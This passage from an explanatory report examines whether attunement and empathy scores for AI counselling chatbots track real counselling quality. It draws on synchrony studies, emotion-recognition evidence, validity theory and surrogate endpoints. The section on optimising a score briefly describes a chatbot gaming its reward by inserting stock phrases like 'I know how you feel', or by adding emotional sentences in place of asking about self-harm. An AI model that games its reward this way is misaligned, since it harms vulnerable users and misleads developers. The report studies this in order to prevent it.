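Yassen and colleagues scored each session by averaging the correlations over all windows and lags, ignoring the minus signs. A counsellor who grows still whenever the client becomes agitated might have a correlation of −0.8, which would count as much as the +0.8 of a counsellor who becomes agitated too. The calm reply to a panicking user in the previous section is another example of responding to agitation with calm. *Electrodermal synchrony of patient and therapist as a predictor of alliance*, a study of 21 therapies, measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of arousal. In one therapy, the patient's and therapist's signals moved strongly in opposite directions, yet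 ratings of their bond were above average.

Some correlation arises by chance. Movement comes in bursts, and a few bursts will coincide even between strangers in different rooms, particularly when the program tests many lags. Researchers therefore compare real pairs with fake ones, such as a client from one session matched with a therapist from another. Yassen and colleagues instead made 100 artificial versions of each person's signal that kept the signal's rhythm but scrambled its timing.

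Real pairs usually score higher than fake pairs made by scrambling the timing. In one study of 84 pairs, the difference in the average strength of movement synchrony had a Cohen's d of 1.1 to 1.2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of spread, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. *Movement Synchrony in the Psychotherapy of Adolescents With Borderline Personality Pathology* found a d of 0.85 in 356 therapy sessions. But a higher score doesn't establish that one person is responding to the other's feelings. Both people may look up because of a knock at the door, and scrambling the timing removes that coincidence along with the real responses.

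The analysis settings also affect the result. Yassen and colleagues tried windows of 10, 30 and 60 seconds for movement before choosing 60, and point out that studies with different windows are hard to compare.

### Generated faces and voices

When the listener is an AI system, researchers can also assess whether its facial reactions are plausible. The REACT challenge (Song, Spitale and colleagues, 2023) is a competition for programs that generate a listener's facial reactions to a video of someone speaking. It describes each frame of the face with 25 numbers: 15 action units, eight emotion categories, valence and arousal.

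Many reactions can suit the same speaker, so the challenge collects real reactions to similar speaker behaviour and compares each generated facial reaction with the closest of them. One measure is a correlation that also penalises a constant gap between the two reactions, and another is a distance that allows for differences in timing. Separate scores measure how varied and realistic the generated reactions are and how closely they synchronise with the speaker. The synchrony score again uses cross-correlation with a time lag.

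It makes sense to keep these scores separate, because a face that always nods politely could be realistic and fairly appropriate but have no variety. However, the recordings are of ordinary conversations and joint tasks, so a high score means that the face resembles an ordinary listener's, which may not be how a counsellor should look when a client describes an assault.

Benchmarks for speech models tend to test whether the model's replies take account of how the user sounds. *SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 7,303 spoken utterances, totalling 8.76 hours, that vary in emotion, accent, age and background sound. A good reply to a sentence spoken sadly should differ from a good reply to the same sentence spoken happily. The researchers graded replies by word overlap with reference answers, by LLM judges and by human ratings, and the LLM judges matched the human ratings more closely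 than word overlap did. The benchmark grades only the wording of replies to single utterances, so a model could score well even if its own tone of voice was inappropriate.

### When voice and face conflict

Averaging the scores from several channels is the simplest way to combine them, but it can hide disagreement between them. Suppose a user says "I'm fine" and the system scores valence, on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), at 0.7 for the words, 0.3 for the voice and 0.2 for the face. The average is 0.4, a slightly unpleasant feeling that matches none of the channels. The most useful observation, that the user's words don't fit their voice and face, is lost.

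Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, flag the conflict instead. They collected 1,441 videos of role-played therapy from YouTube, 164 hours in all, and used one program to estimate valence and arousal from the client's voice and another to estimate them from the face. A moment counts as "emotional dissonance" if

max(|V_voice − V_face|, |A_voice − A_face|) > 0.5,

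where V is valence and A is arousal. If the voice has a valence of 0.2 and an arousal of 0.1, and the face has −0.1 and 0.7, the differences are 0.3 and 0.6. The larger one exceeds 0.5, so the program flags the moment.

The formula leaves out the client's words, even though Haydarov and colleagues describe dissonance as a mismatch between what clients say and their non-verbal signals. It would not flag a client who says "I'm fine" with a sad voice and an equally sad face.

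They then asked four LLMs to write the therapist's next reply. The models received the dialogue either alone or with emotion labels, valence and arousal values, or the words "emotional dissonance" before the flagged lines. Five psychologists rated replies for 100 videos on empathy, applicability (whether the reply was relevant and practical) and comprehensiveness, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

In this experiment with AI systems, all three kinds of information about the client's feelings raised the replies' empathy ratings, and the dissonance flag did no better than plain labels. The size of the gain is unclear. The pooled analysis gives 0.39 to 0.45 points, but the gains listed for GPT-4o and Gemini are all below 0.14, and the paper describes the other two models as similar. The information didn't make the replies more useful, since their ratings for applicability and comprehensiveness didn't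 improve.

The psychologists also disagreed about what was empathic. Three had master's degrees and an average of five years' experience. The other two had doctorates, more than 15 years' experience and a background in cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. For empathy, kappa was 0.69 within the first group and 0.54 within the second, but only about 0.05 between the groups.

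GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, gave higher ratings than the experts, and its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.16 for empathy, 0.11 for applicability and 0.19 for comprehensiveness). Some of this mismatch is probably due to disagreement between the two groups of experts, since no judge could agree closely with both. But the result still doesn't support replacing either group with GPT-4o.

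### Whether faces and voices reveal feelings

These methods assume that a program can infer a feeling from a facial movement or a tone of voice. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and concluded that the link is weak. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they aren't angry, for instance when concentrating. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. A program can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong to infer anger.

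Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) see more regularity. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, they used software to label expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Each of the 16 expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But Barrett and colleagues' objection still applies to attunement scores, because the people in the videos didn't report what they felt, and a pattern across millions of videos may not show what one user feels at one moment.

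Emotion estimates from the voice are no more reliable than those from the face. In the role-played therapy videos, Haydarov and colleagues found that voice estimates tended to be more positive than face estimates. It is impossible to tell which is closer to the person's feelings without asking them, and the people in these videos were often acting. A score could therefore improve or worsen just because a developer switched from audio to video.

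Even if voices did reveal feelings, a model would have to interpret the same recording the same way each time. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this with 15 recorded calls to a contact centre, divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received the audio with an accurate transcript and scored every segment four times under identical conditions.

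They measured repeatability with a form of the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W).

Here B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between repeated runs on the same segment, and k is the number of runs. If B is 10, W is 2 and k is 4, the ICC is 8/16, or 0.50, so a single score is only moderately repeatable. The ICC for the average of the four runs is (B − W)/B, or 0.80.

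Of 213 metrics, only 31 reached an ICC of 0.90 for single runs in all three models. Simple counts and lengths were stable, while metrics that required interpretation often weren't. The affect alignment group, which had about 60 metrics and is the closest to attunement, averaged an ICC of 0.50 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.45 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.78 in GPT-4o audio.

The newer version of Gemini did better than the older one on engagement metrics, where the average rose from 0.67 to 0.99, but slightly worse on affect alignment. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be more consistent, though that would need testing.

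Researchers can average repeated runs when they score old recordings, but this is less practical for a voice chatbot that has to answer within a second. Averaging also doesn't make models agree with each other. Of the 31 most repeatable metrics, only nine had nearly the same values in all three models. Repeatability is also a low standard, since a model can misread a user the same way every time.

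### Counsellors' voices and callers' distress

*Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals of Mental Health* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect a counsellor's voice, empathy and results. It covers 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline, all answered by female counsellors. Two annotators with helpline experience rated the counsellor's empathy on three scales and estimated the caller's distress, from 0 to 10, at the start and end of each call.

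| Scale used to rate the counsellor | Correlation with distress at the start | Correlation with distress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived emotional intelligence | −0.01 | −0.41 |
| Active, empathic listening | 0.10 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Single overall rating of empathy | −0.02 | −0.44 |

Annotators rated callers as less distressed at the end of calls in which they rated the counsellor as more empathic. Distress at the start was unrelated to empathy, so the counsellors weren't simply more empathic with callers who were already calm. But the same annotators judged both empathy and distress, most calls had only one annotator, and the callers gave no ratings. An annotator who heard a call end well may have rated the counsellor as more empathic because of it.

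These correlations also rely on annotators' judgments of the whole call, including the words, and not on measurements of the voice. In a separate analysis, Sanjeewa and colleagues extracted 55 vocal features from 30-millisecond frames and tried to predict whether a segment had been rated high or low in empathy. Their best model had an AUC of 0.617, which means it would rank a randomly chosen high-empathy segment above a randomly chosen low-empathy one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

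The reported accuracy of 69% to 75% is about what you would get by always choosing the larger class, which contained 497 of the 643 segments (77%). The paper describes those 497 segments as low in empathy in one place and high in another, which casts doubt on its suggestion that empathic voices are quieter and clearer. The predictions got worse when the researchers added an annotator from a different cultural background and calls from counsellors who weren't women.

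The study therefore supports a link between perceived empathy and perceived relief in human calls. It doesn't show that a program could score empathy from sound alone, and it didn't test whether the vocal features predicted distress.

A recording can also reveal more about the client than about the helper. *What do these sounds tell us about the therapeutic alliance* (Nof, Amir and colleagues, 2021) analysed clients' voices in the first three minutes of an intake interview, before they had met their therapist. The sample was 38 people in a trial of treatment for depression, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. When clients had more jitter in their voices and paused for a larger share of the time, their alliances strengthened less over the course of treatment. The model explained 22% of the variation in how the alliance developed. The sample is small, but the finding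 suggests that any score that uses both voices might rate a counsellor badly because of who their clients were.

### Synchrony and the results of therapy

The case for synchrony is plausible, and some of the early evidence was encouraging. Koole and Tschacher (2016), in *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, argue that moving together helps two people's brains coordinate, which gives each better access to the other's inner state and strengthens the alliance. They cite simulated sessions in which therapists told to synchronise with the client seemed more empathic. *Applications of synergetics in psychology* describes a study of 104 real sessions in which movement synchrony exceeded chance and predicted how patients rated the alliance afterwards.

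Other studies found the reverse. *Vocal Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (Reich, Berman and colleagues, 2014) measured how closely the pitch of therapists and clients matched. Their pitch synchronised, but more synchrony went with a poorer relationship and greater distress.

Paulick, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonverbal Synchrony*, studied movement in 143 patients and found that those who improved had a medium level of synchrony. Those who dropped out without improving had the lowest level, and those who hadn't improved but ended therapy by agreement had the highest. This pattern would not show up in a correlation. Perhaps some of the most synchronised pairs got on comfortably and avoided difficult work, although the data can't confirm this. If medium synchrony is best, ranking counsellors by synchrony would put some of the least effective at the top.

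The meta-analysis *Association between nonverbal synchrony, alliance, and outcome in psychotherapy* (Jennissen, Huber and colleagues, 2024) pooled 23 publications from 13 trials and found almost no overall relation between synchrony and therapy results. In the table, a positive correlation means that more synchrony went with a better result.

| Comparison | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| All types of synchrony, all results | 0.03 | 0.644 |
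| All types, working alliance | 0.06 | 0.316 |
| All types, symptoms | −0.06 | 0.320 |
| All types, interpersonal problems | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| Vocal pitch only, all results | −0.20 | 0.011 |
| Physiological signals only, all results | 0.32 | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relation, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Only the last two rows meet this standard, and they point in opposite directions. The 13 trials are divided among movement, pitch, physiology and hormones, so each estimate rests on only a few trials. Still, these studies don't support rewarding a voice chatbot for matching its users' pitch, and they give some reason to expect that doing so would cause harm.

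One explanation for the negative results is that therapists synchronise more when the relationship is in trouble. In *Nonverbal Synchrony as a Marker of Alliance Ruptures*, Deres-Cohen, Dolev-Amit and colleagues (2022) analysed 418 sessions and linked higher synchrony to confrontations, in which the client complains about or attacks the therapist or the treatment. They suggest that therapists were working harder to hold the alliance together. They found no link between synchrony and the other kind of rupture, in which the client withdraws. *Dyadic nonverbal synchrony during pre and post music therapy interventions* describes a similar result from coaching, where synchrony seemed to act as a "corrective mechanism" in pairs with less stable alliances. If this explanation is right, high synchrony may reflect both a therapist's skill and a strained relationship.

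The value of synchrony also depends on what the two people are matching. If a client's voice rises in distress and the therapist's rises with it, they are synchronised but neither is calming down. *Dampening versus amplification* (2025) examined 9,324 measurements of vocal arousal from 30 depressed clients and their nine therapists, and concluded that mutual regulation of emotion may contribute to change in sessions where arousal falls overall. A research group at Bar-Ilan University reports a comparable finding for physiological signals. Synchrony during productive emotional experiences was associated with clients' favourable evaluations of the session, but synchrony during unproductive ones was not.

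Whether the therapist or the patient leads may also matter. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a systematic review, includes a study in which therapist-led synchrony was associated with fewer interpersonal problems and patient-led synchrony with worse outcomes. A single score that averages over positive and negative lags would not show who led.

Finally, comparing synchrony between pairs is different from comparing it between one pair's sessions. *Nonverbal Synchrony and the Alliance in Psychotherapy for Major Depression*, a study of 86 patients, proposes that earlier results were inconsistent partly because researchers had mixed the two. The study of adolescents with borderline personality disorder shows how the results can differ. More synchrony went with a larger reduction in impairment over treatment (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), but also with slightly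 lower ratings after sessions (−0.1). The impairment result comes from only 16 therapies, so it may not replicate.

Except for the simulated sessions that Koole and Tschacher cite, these studies observed sessions as they happened, so they can't separate the effect of synchrony from the reasons for it. Yassen and colleagues ran an experiment on one of those reasons, the purpose of the conversation, with 84 pairs of students who didn't know each other. In each pair, one student played the therapist and the other brought two real problems. They talked for 13 minutes to explore feelings and another 13 to find solutions, and half the pairs did these in the opposite order.

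The therapists rated their own empathy higher when they were exploring feelings (58.4 against 56.3 on a version of the Barrett-Lennard inventory), but the clients' ratings did not differ significantly (58.4 against 58.2). Asking the therapists to be more empathic evidently changed their own impression more than their clients'.

Synchrony in movement, skin conductance and a measure of heart rhythm didn't differ between the two kinds of conversation either, once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. Order mattered somewhat, because pairs who began with solutions moved less in synchrony when they turned to feelings. Therapists reported a stronger bond when peak movement synchrony was higher, but only in the conversations about solutions, and clients' ratings showed no such pattern. The analysis used 96 statistical models, so these scattered results need repeating before anyone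 relies on them.

The participants were students without formal training in psychotherapy, and real clients might respond differently. Still, the clients rated agreement on goals and tasks higher in the conversation that looked for solutions (4.8 out of 5) than in the one that explored feelings (3.9). None of the synchrony measures was related to those ratings.

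## When a score may stand in for quality

A developer who releases the chatbot with the highest attunement score, expecting it to be the best counsellor, assumes that the scoring program reads users correctly, that it scores the fit of the replies correctly, and that fit makes counselling better. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have developed ways to check assumptions like these. Medical researchers apply a stricter test before they use a quick measurement instead of a patient's health as the outcome of a trial.

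### Validity as an argument

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition from psychological testing to AI evaluation and stresses that validity also depends on the claim someone wants to make. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.8 for attunement. A few hundred expert ratings could check the modest claim that experts would rate its replies as empathic. The claim that it understands people concerns an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly, and the claim that it relieves depression concerns a different result.

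*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out something important (construct underrepresentation) or reflect something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance). An attunement score used to measure counselling quality has the first fault if it leaves out safety and the second if it goes up whenever replies get longer. Messick thinks every assessment has both faults to some extent, so the practical problem is finding out how serious they are.

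The testing researcher Michael Kane turned this kind of thinking into a procedure. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains, the first step is to write down the chain of inferences that leads from the scores to a decision, and the second is to judge how well the evidence supports it. *Validation of educational assessments* adds that any inference in the chain may be unjustified. For an attunement score, the chain has four links:

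- The user's words, voice or face reflect what the user feels.
- The score reflects how well the reply fits that feeling.
- Replies that fit better are better counselling.
- The relation between score and quality survives when people use the score to choose or train systems.

Strong evidence for one link can't make up for the failure of another. A program might detect sadness perfectly and still give high scores to replies that don't help sad people.

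Developers of AI benchmarks often publish them without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% presented evidence of validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Where developers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as any definition of empathy would be.

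### Whether the score reflects fit

Repeatability is the easiest property to check. Random noise weakens correlations, so a score with an ICC of 0.50 can't be expected to correlate above √0.50, or about 0.71, with anything else, including what users feel.

Users' own reports of their emotions, such as the tags in AttuneBench, are better evidence than agreement between two LLMs, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. A program should predict these tags more accurately than a trivial rule does. If users tag 40% of their turns as sad, a program that always answers "sad" is right 40% of the time, and a model that is right 42% of the time is only slightly better. People sometimes misjudge or hide their feelings, so it isn't realistic to expect a program to match their tags perfectly.

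The score also has to measure something distinct from simpler qualities such as length and politeness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual statistical test, in which measures of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). An attunement score should therefore correlate more strongly with users' ratings of feeling understood than with the reply's word count.

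Experiments can test this more directly. A researcher can add courteous but empty sentences to a reply, and if the score rises, it partly reflects padding. The researcher can also take a reply to someone who is grieving and pair it with another user's message about a promotion. If the score hardly changes, it isn't measuring how well the reply fits the message. Stock phrases could fool the EPITOME classifier, so it would probably do badly on both tests.

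A score that works for one group of users may not work for another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that good evidence in one condition doesn't guarantee that a measure is equivalent across conditions. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* likewise warns that evidence of validity does not "travel" with an assessment tool, and says researchers should collect it again for each new population and use.

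Suppose users in two countries feel equally well understood, but a program scores the replies 0.8 on average in one country and 0.6 in the other, perhaps because people in the second express distress less openly. The scores could correlate equally well with users' reports in both countries, yet a ranking based on them would penalise counsellors who worked in the second. Researchers therefore need to compare average scores, as well as correlations, across languages, cultures and disabilities.

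### Whether fit predicts quality

Even a perfect measure of fit can't stand in for quality unless the two are related. Whether they are depends on how researchers measure quality, because a score could predict an expert's MITI marks but not whether clients recover. To support a claim about recovery, a score should predict later improvement better than easily collected information such as reply length or the client's initial distress.

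Suppose an attunement score correlates 0.28 with improvement, reply length correlates 0.40 with improvement, and the score and length correlate 0.60 with each other. The partial correlation is what remains between the score and improvement once length has been taken out of both:

(0.28 − 0.60 × 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.40²)] ≈ 0.05.

Almost all of the score's apparent value came from length, and a word counter would have predicted improvement better.

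Researchers who have no data on outcomes may be tempted to argue in two steps. The score agrees with human ratings of empathy, and human ratings of empathy predict outcome, so the score must predict outcome. Suppose the first correlation is 0.7. For the second, take 0.28, which is roughly what Elliott and colleagues found for human therapists in 2018. If r₁₂ is the correlation between score and ratings, and r₂₃ the one between ratings and outcome, the correlation between score and outcome has to lie between

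r₁₂r₂₃ − √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)] and r₁₂r₂₃ + √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)].

The product is 0.7 × 0.28, or 0.196, and the square root is √(0.51 × 0.9216), or about 0.686. The correlation between score and outcome can therefore be anywhere from about −0.49 to 0.88. A score that agrees well with human raters could predict outcome better than their ratings do, or it could be higher for replies that go with worse outcomes.

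The range is so wide because a correlation of 0.7 means the ratings account for only 49% of the variation in the score. The other 51% might be noise or something that matters to clients, such as a habit of writing long replies or avoiding difficult questions. The extremes are unlikely, since they require this remainder to be perfectly correlated with the part of the outcome that the ratings don't explain. But a partial correlation of about −0.3 between the two is enough to reduce the correlation between score and outcome to zero.

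These two correlations alone guarantee a positive relation with outcome only if the score correlates above 0.96 with the human ratings. This assumes that both correlations come from the same kind of conversation, so it doesn't apply if one comes from chatbots and the other from human therapists. Finding out whether a score predicts outcome requires measuring both in the same people.

Now suppose someone has done that and the score's correlation with outcome really is 0.28. In a bivariate normal model, each quantity follows a bell curve and the two have a straight-line relation with random scatter around it. If you pick two cases at random, the probability that the one with the higher score also has the better outcome is

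½ + arcsin(r) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.28 this is 0.5 + 0.284/3.142, or about 59%. Choosing by score beats tossing a coin, but it picks the worse case about 41% of the time. A large gap between the scores helps less than one might expect. When two cases are two standard deviations apart, the higher-scoring one has the better outcome about 66% of the time.

A weak correlation like this can still be useful for studying thousands of cases, where small differences add up, but it is poor grounds for telling one client that their chatbot is working. A developer also can't use it to judge how reliably the score would rank whole chatbots, because score and quality may correlate more or less strongly across chatbots' averages than across individual cases.

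### The stricter test for surrogates

Medical researchers often use blood pressure as a surrogate, a measure that takes the place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. Blood pressure changes within weeks, whereas a trial that counts strokes can take years. Researchers have learned to require more than a correlation between a surrogate and the outcome it replaces.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the classic definition. If a trial of two treatments finds no difference on the surrogate, it should be safe to conclude that there is no difference on the true result, and the same should hold when the trial does find a difference. His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the whole effect of treatment on the true result. His own formula concerns the rate of events such as deaths over time. For a trial that compares chatbots, a simpler version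 is

E(Y | S, Z) = E(Y | S),

where Y is the client's outcome, S is the attunement score, Z is the chatbot the client used, and E is the expected value. Once you know the score, knowing which chatbot the client used should tell you nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a difference in scores would have no consequences.

A treatment can fail this test by affecting people in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. Prentice gives the example of a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects. In counselling, two chatbots might have identical attunement scores, but only one tells people who have suddenly stopped their antidepressants to ring a doctor. Their users would fare differently despite the identical scores, so the score isn't a surrogate for comparing these chatbots.

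Whether a measure is a surrogate also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a score that could stand in for outcome among human counsellors with similar training might fail among chatbots, which can differ from one another in ways that trained counsellors rarely do, such as in whether they invent facts about medication.

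Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask for two kinds of evidence instead. An individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. A trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers can establish the trial-level association only by comparing many randomised trials.

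Blood pressure has strong evidence of both kinds. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in systolic pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They contrast this with a trial that relied on parathyroid hormone levels, where the only evidence was that patients with very high levels die or break bones more often. Many surrogates are weak. In a systematic review of cancer trials, treatment effects on 52% of surrogates correlated at 0.7 or less with effects on survival, and the correlation reached 0.85 for only 23%.

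In counselling too, one of the two associations can hold without the other. Five hypothetical randomised trials each compared a new version of a chatbot with the old one. In every trial, users who received higher-scoring replies improved more, perhaps because articulate users get better replies and also recover faster.

| Trial | Gain in average attunement score | Extra improvement on the Outcome Questionnaire-45 |
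|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 3 points |
| B | 0.10 | 1 point |
| C | 0.15 | 4 points |
| D | 0.20 | 0 points |
| E | 0.25 | 2 points |

Across the trials, the gain in score and the extra improvement correlated at −0.3. Version D raised attunement considerably but produced no extra improvement. A developer who relied on the association between score and improvement among users would have been wrong about which new versions were worth releasing.

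A treatment can improve a surrogate that is positively related to the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this "surrogate paradox" and notes that meeting Prentice's criteria doesn't prove a causal relation, since something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Manyara and colleagues say that trials with surrogates are also bad at finding harms because they tend to be smaller and shorter. This matters for chatbots, whose most serious failures, such as missing a suicide risk, may be rare. Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a surrogate consider recording the true outcome as well, which would let others test the surrogate later.

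### Between counsellors and within one counsellor's sessions

A similar mistake is to assume that what distinguishes good counsellors from poor ones also distinguishes a counsellor's good sessions from their bad ones. In this invented example, two counsellors each have three sessions, and a higher number means more attunement or more improvement.

| Counsellor | Attunement in each session | Client's improvement | Averages |
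|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Ben | 6, 7, 8 | 9, 8, 7 | 7 and 8 |

Ben is more attuned on average and his clients improve more. If a researcher pools all six sessions, attunement and improvement correlate at 0.54. But within each counsellor's own sessions, one extra point of attunement goes with one point less improvement.

This could happen if Ben is simply more skilled, which raises his attunement and his clients' improvement together. Within each counsellor's work, the most attuned sessions might be those in which a client was in crisis and needed close attention, and clients in crisis improve less in the short term. Researchers can separate the two relations with a regression that includes each counsellor's average score and each session's distance from that average:

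improvement = a + b × (counsellor's average) + c × (session score − counsellor's average).

Here b, the relation between counsellors, is +1, while c, the relation within a counsellor's sessions, is −1.

Which of them matters depends on the decision. A clinic choosing whom to hire would care about b. A supervisor advising Ana would care more about c, although even c can't establish that changing her style would change how much her clients improve. Her clients might do worse if she listened less in a crisis.

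The same distinction applies to chatbots. Those with higher scores may have better outcomes because their developers also spent more on safety and on testing with clinicians. Changing one chatbot's instructions to raise its attunement would not add that safety work or testing. To learn what the change does, the developer has to assign users at random to the old or new instructions and compare their outcomes.

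### What happens when people optimise a score

Choosing systems by score is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose score and outcome correlate at 0.28 across 100 versions of a chatbot, and the developer keeps the version with the highest score. Under the bivariate normal model, that version's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but its expected outcome will be only about 0.7 above. Its high score comes partly from luck or from qualities unrelated to outcome. It is still a better choice than a random version, so optimising a weak score isn't always harmful.

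However, this calculation assumes that the relation between score and outcome stays the same, and training can change it. When people write to each other, a phrase such as "I know how you feel" may accompany real attention and so help predict which replies are good. Once a chatbot has learned to put the phrase in every reply, the phrase no longer helps predict which ones are good.

Training can also push scores beyond the range researchers have tested. They might find that quality rises with attunement between 0.4 and 0.8 but never see a conversation that scores 0.98. If the best level is in the middle, as Paulick and colleagues found for synchrony in movement, optimising past it makes the counselling worse. Because replies are limited in length, rewarding emotional fit may also lead a chatbot to add another sentence about shame instead of asking about self-harm.

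Salaudeen and colleagues warn, about benchmarks in general, that more training may amount to "teaching to the test" if the benchmark doesn't capture the ability developers care about. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating. When many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that work well on it, and over time the whole field can overfit to it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private. This helps if a model has memorised the items, but a scorer that rewards stock phrases will reward them on private items too.

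A better check is to keep a separate measure of quality out of training. At several points during training, a developer could ask clinicians who don't know the scores to grade a sample of conversations for skill and safety, and follow some users to see how they fare. If these measures rise along with the attunement score, the score has tracked quality so far. If they stall or fall while the score keeps rising, it no longer does, and further training on the score would be a mistake. The developer would need to repeat the check for each new model, since a stronger model may raise the score in ways a weaker one didn't.

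Testing theorists disagree about whether the bad consequences of using a score can make it invalid. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether its use is justified. On his view, a score might measure emotional fit accurately and still be a bad training reward. Messick treats the two concerns as inseparable, and counts bad consequences against a score's validity when they arise because the score omits something it should measure or includes something it shouldn't. A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both positions require separate evidence for using the score as a reward.

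There is also a pragmatic objection to the whole chain of links. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that a score that predicts reliably may be valid for prediction even if nobody is sure what it measures. By that standard, a score could help compare existing chatbots without reflecting users' feelings at all. This is reasonable as long as the chatbots stay the same. Once developers train on the score, they need to know why it predicts outcomes, because training may preserve whatever raises the score and lose whatever helped users.

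### What each use requires

The same evidence can be enough for one use and too little for another. In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, surgical teams' scores for preparing a robot were good enough to guide training, but not yet to justify accreditation. Using scores for feedback also requires evidence that the feedback is useful. The physicians' programme in *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* set out to show both that its assessments were sound and that its feedback was useful for professional development. Attunement scores need more evidence for uses where a wrong score could do more harm.

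| Use | Evidence needed | Finding that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Research description | Repeatable scores that agree with users' own reports in each group studied | Scores mostly follow length or politeness |
| Feedback to counsellors | The above, a positive relation within counsellors' own sessions, and a trial in which feedback improves their work | Counsellors raise their scores but independent raters see no gain in skill |
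| Ranking models | Equally accurate scoring of every model, margins of error, a relation with quality across models, and a separate safety test | The order changes with the judge or with reply length |
| Training reward | Independent measures of skill, safety and outcome that keep improving as the score rises | The score rises while any of them falls |
| Clinical approval | Randomised trials that measure outcomes and harms, or a strong trial-level association from many trials of similar systems and users | Systems with higher scores don't produce better outcomes, or they cause more harm |

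## Human therapists: empathy, accuracy and reflection against outcome

Clients who feel understood by their therapists tend to improve more. But therapists who correctly predict how clients will describe themselves haven't had clearly better results, and neither have therapists who reflect more often. Attunement scores usually measure correct inferences about feelings or replies that look empathic, so they may be closer to these two weaker predictors than to whether clients feel understood.

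### Four ways to measure a therapist's empathy

The 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Therapist empathy correlated with client outcome at 0.28 on average, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcome. The relation generally held across schools of therapy and types of problem.

The studies' results spread considerably wider than the 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.33, which shows only the uncertainty about the average. In the 2011 version of the meta-analysis, which had 59 samples and an average of 0.31, Elliott and colleagues estimated that 73% of the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance. Empathy probably matters much more in some settings than in others, but researchers have identified few of the reasons.

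One reason is the method of measuring empathy. The 2011 version gives separate figures for four methods.

| Measure | What happens | Sets of results | Average r with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | The client fills in a form such as the Barrett-Lennard inventory | 38 | 0.32 |
| Observer's rating | Trained raters listen to excerpts, often two to five minutes long | 27 | 0.25 |
| Therapist's rating | Therapists rate their own empathy | 11 | 0.20 |
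| Empathic accuracy | The therapist predicts the client's answers to a questionnaire | 5 | 0.08 |

Only the figure for accuracy could easily be due to chance. Clients' ratings predicted outcome significantly better than accuracy did, but not significantly better than observers' ratings did. The 2018 update also found that accuracy was the weakest predictor, and Mad in America, a news site critical of psychiatry, reports that clients' ratings were again the strongest.

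An attunement score that starts from an inferred emotional state depends on something like empathic accuracy. If accuracy contributes little to clients' improvement, a developer could make a chatbot much better at recognising shame without making it more helpful to ashamed users. In the 2011 chapter, Elliott and colleagues see no evidence that accurately predicting clients' views of themselves is effective, and they advise therapists to hold their empathy "lightly, ready to be corrected".

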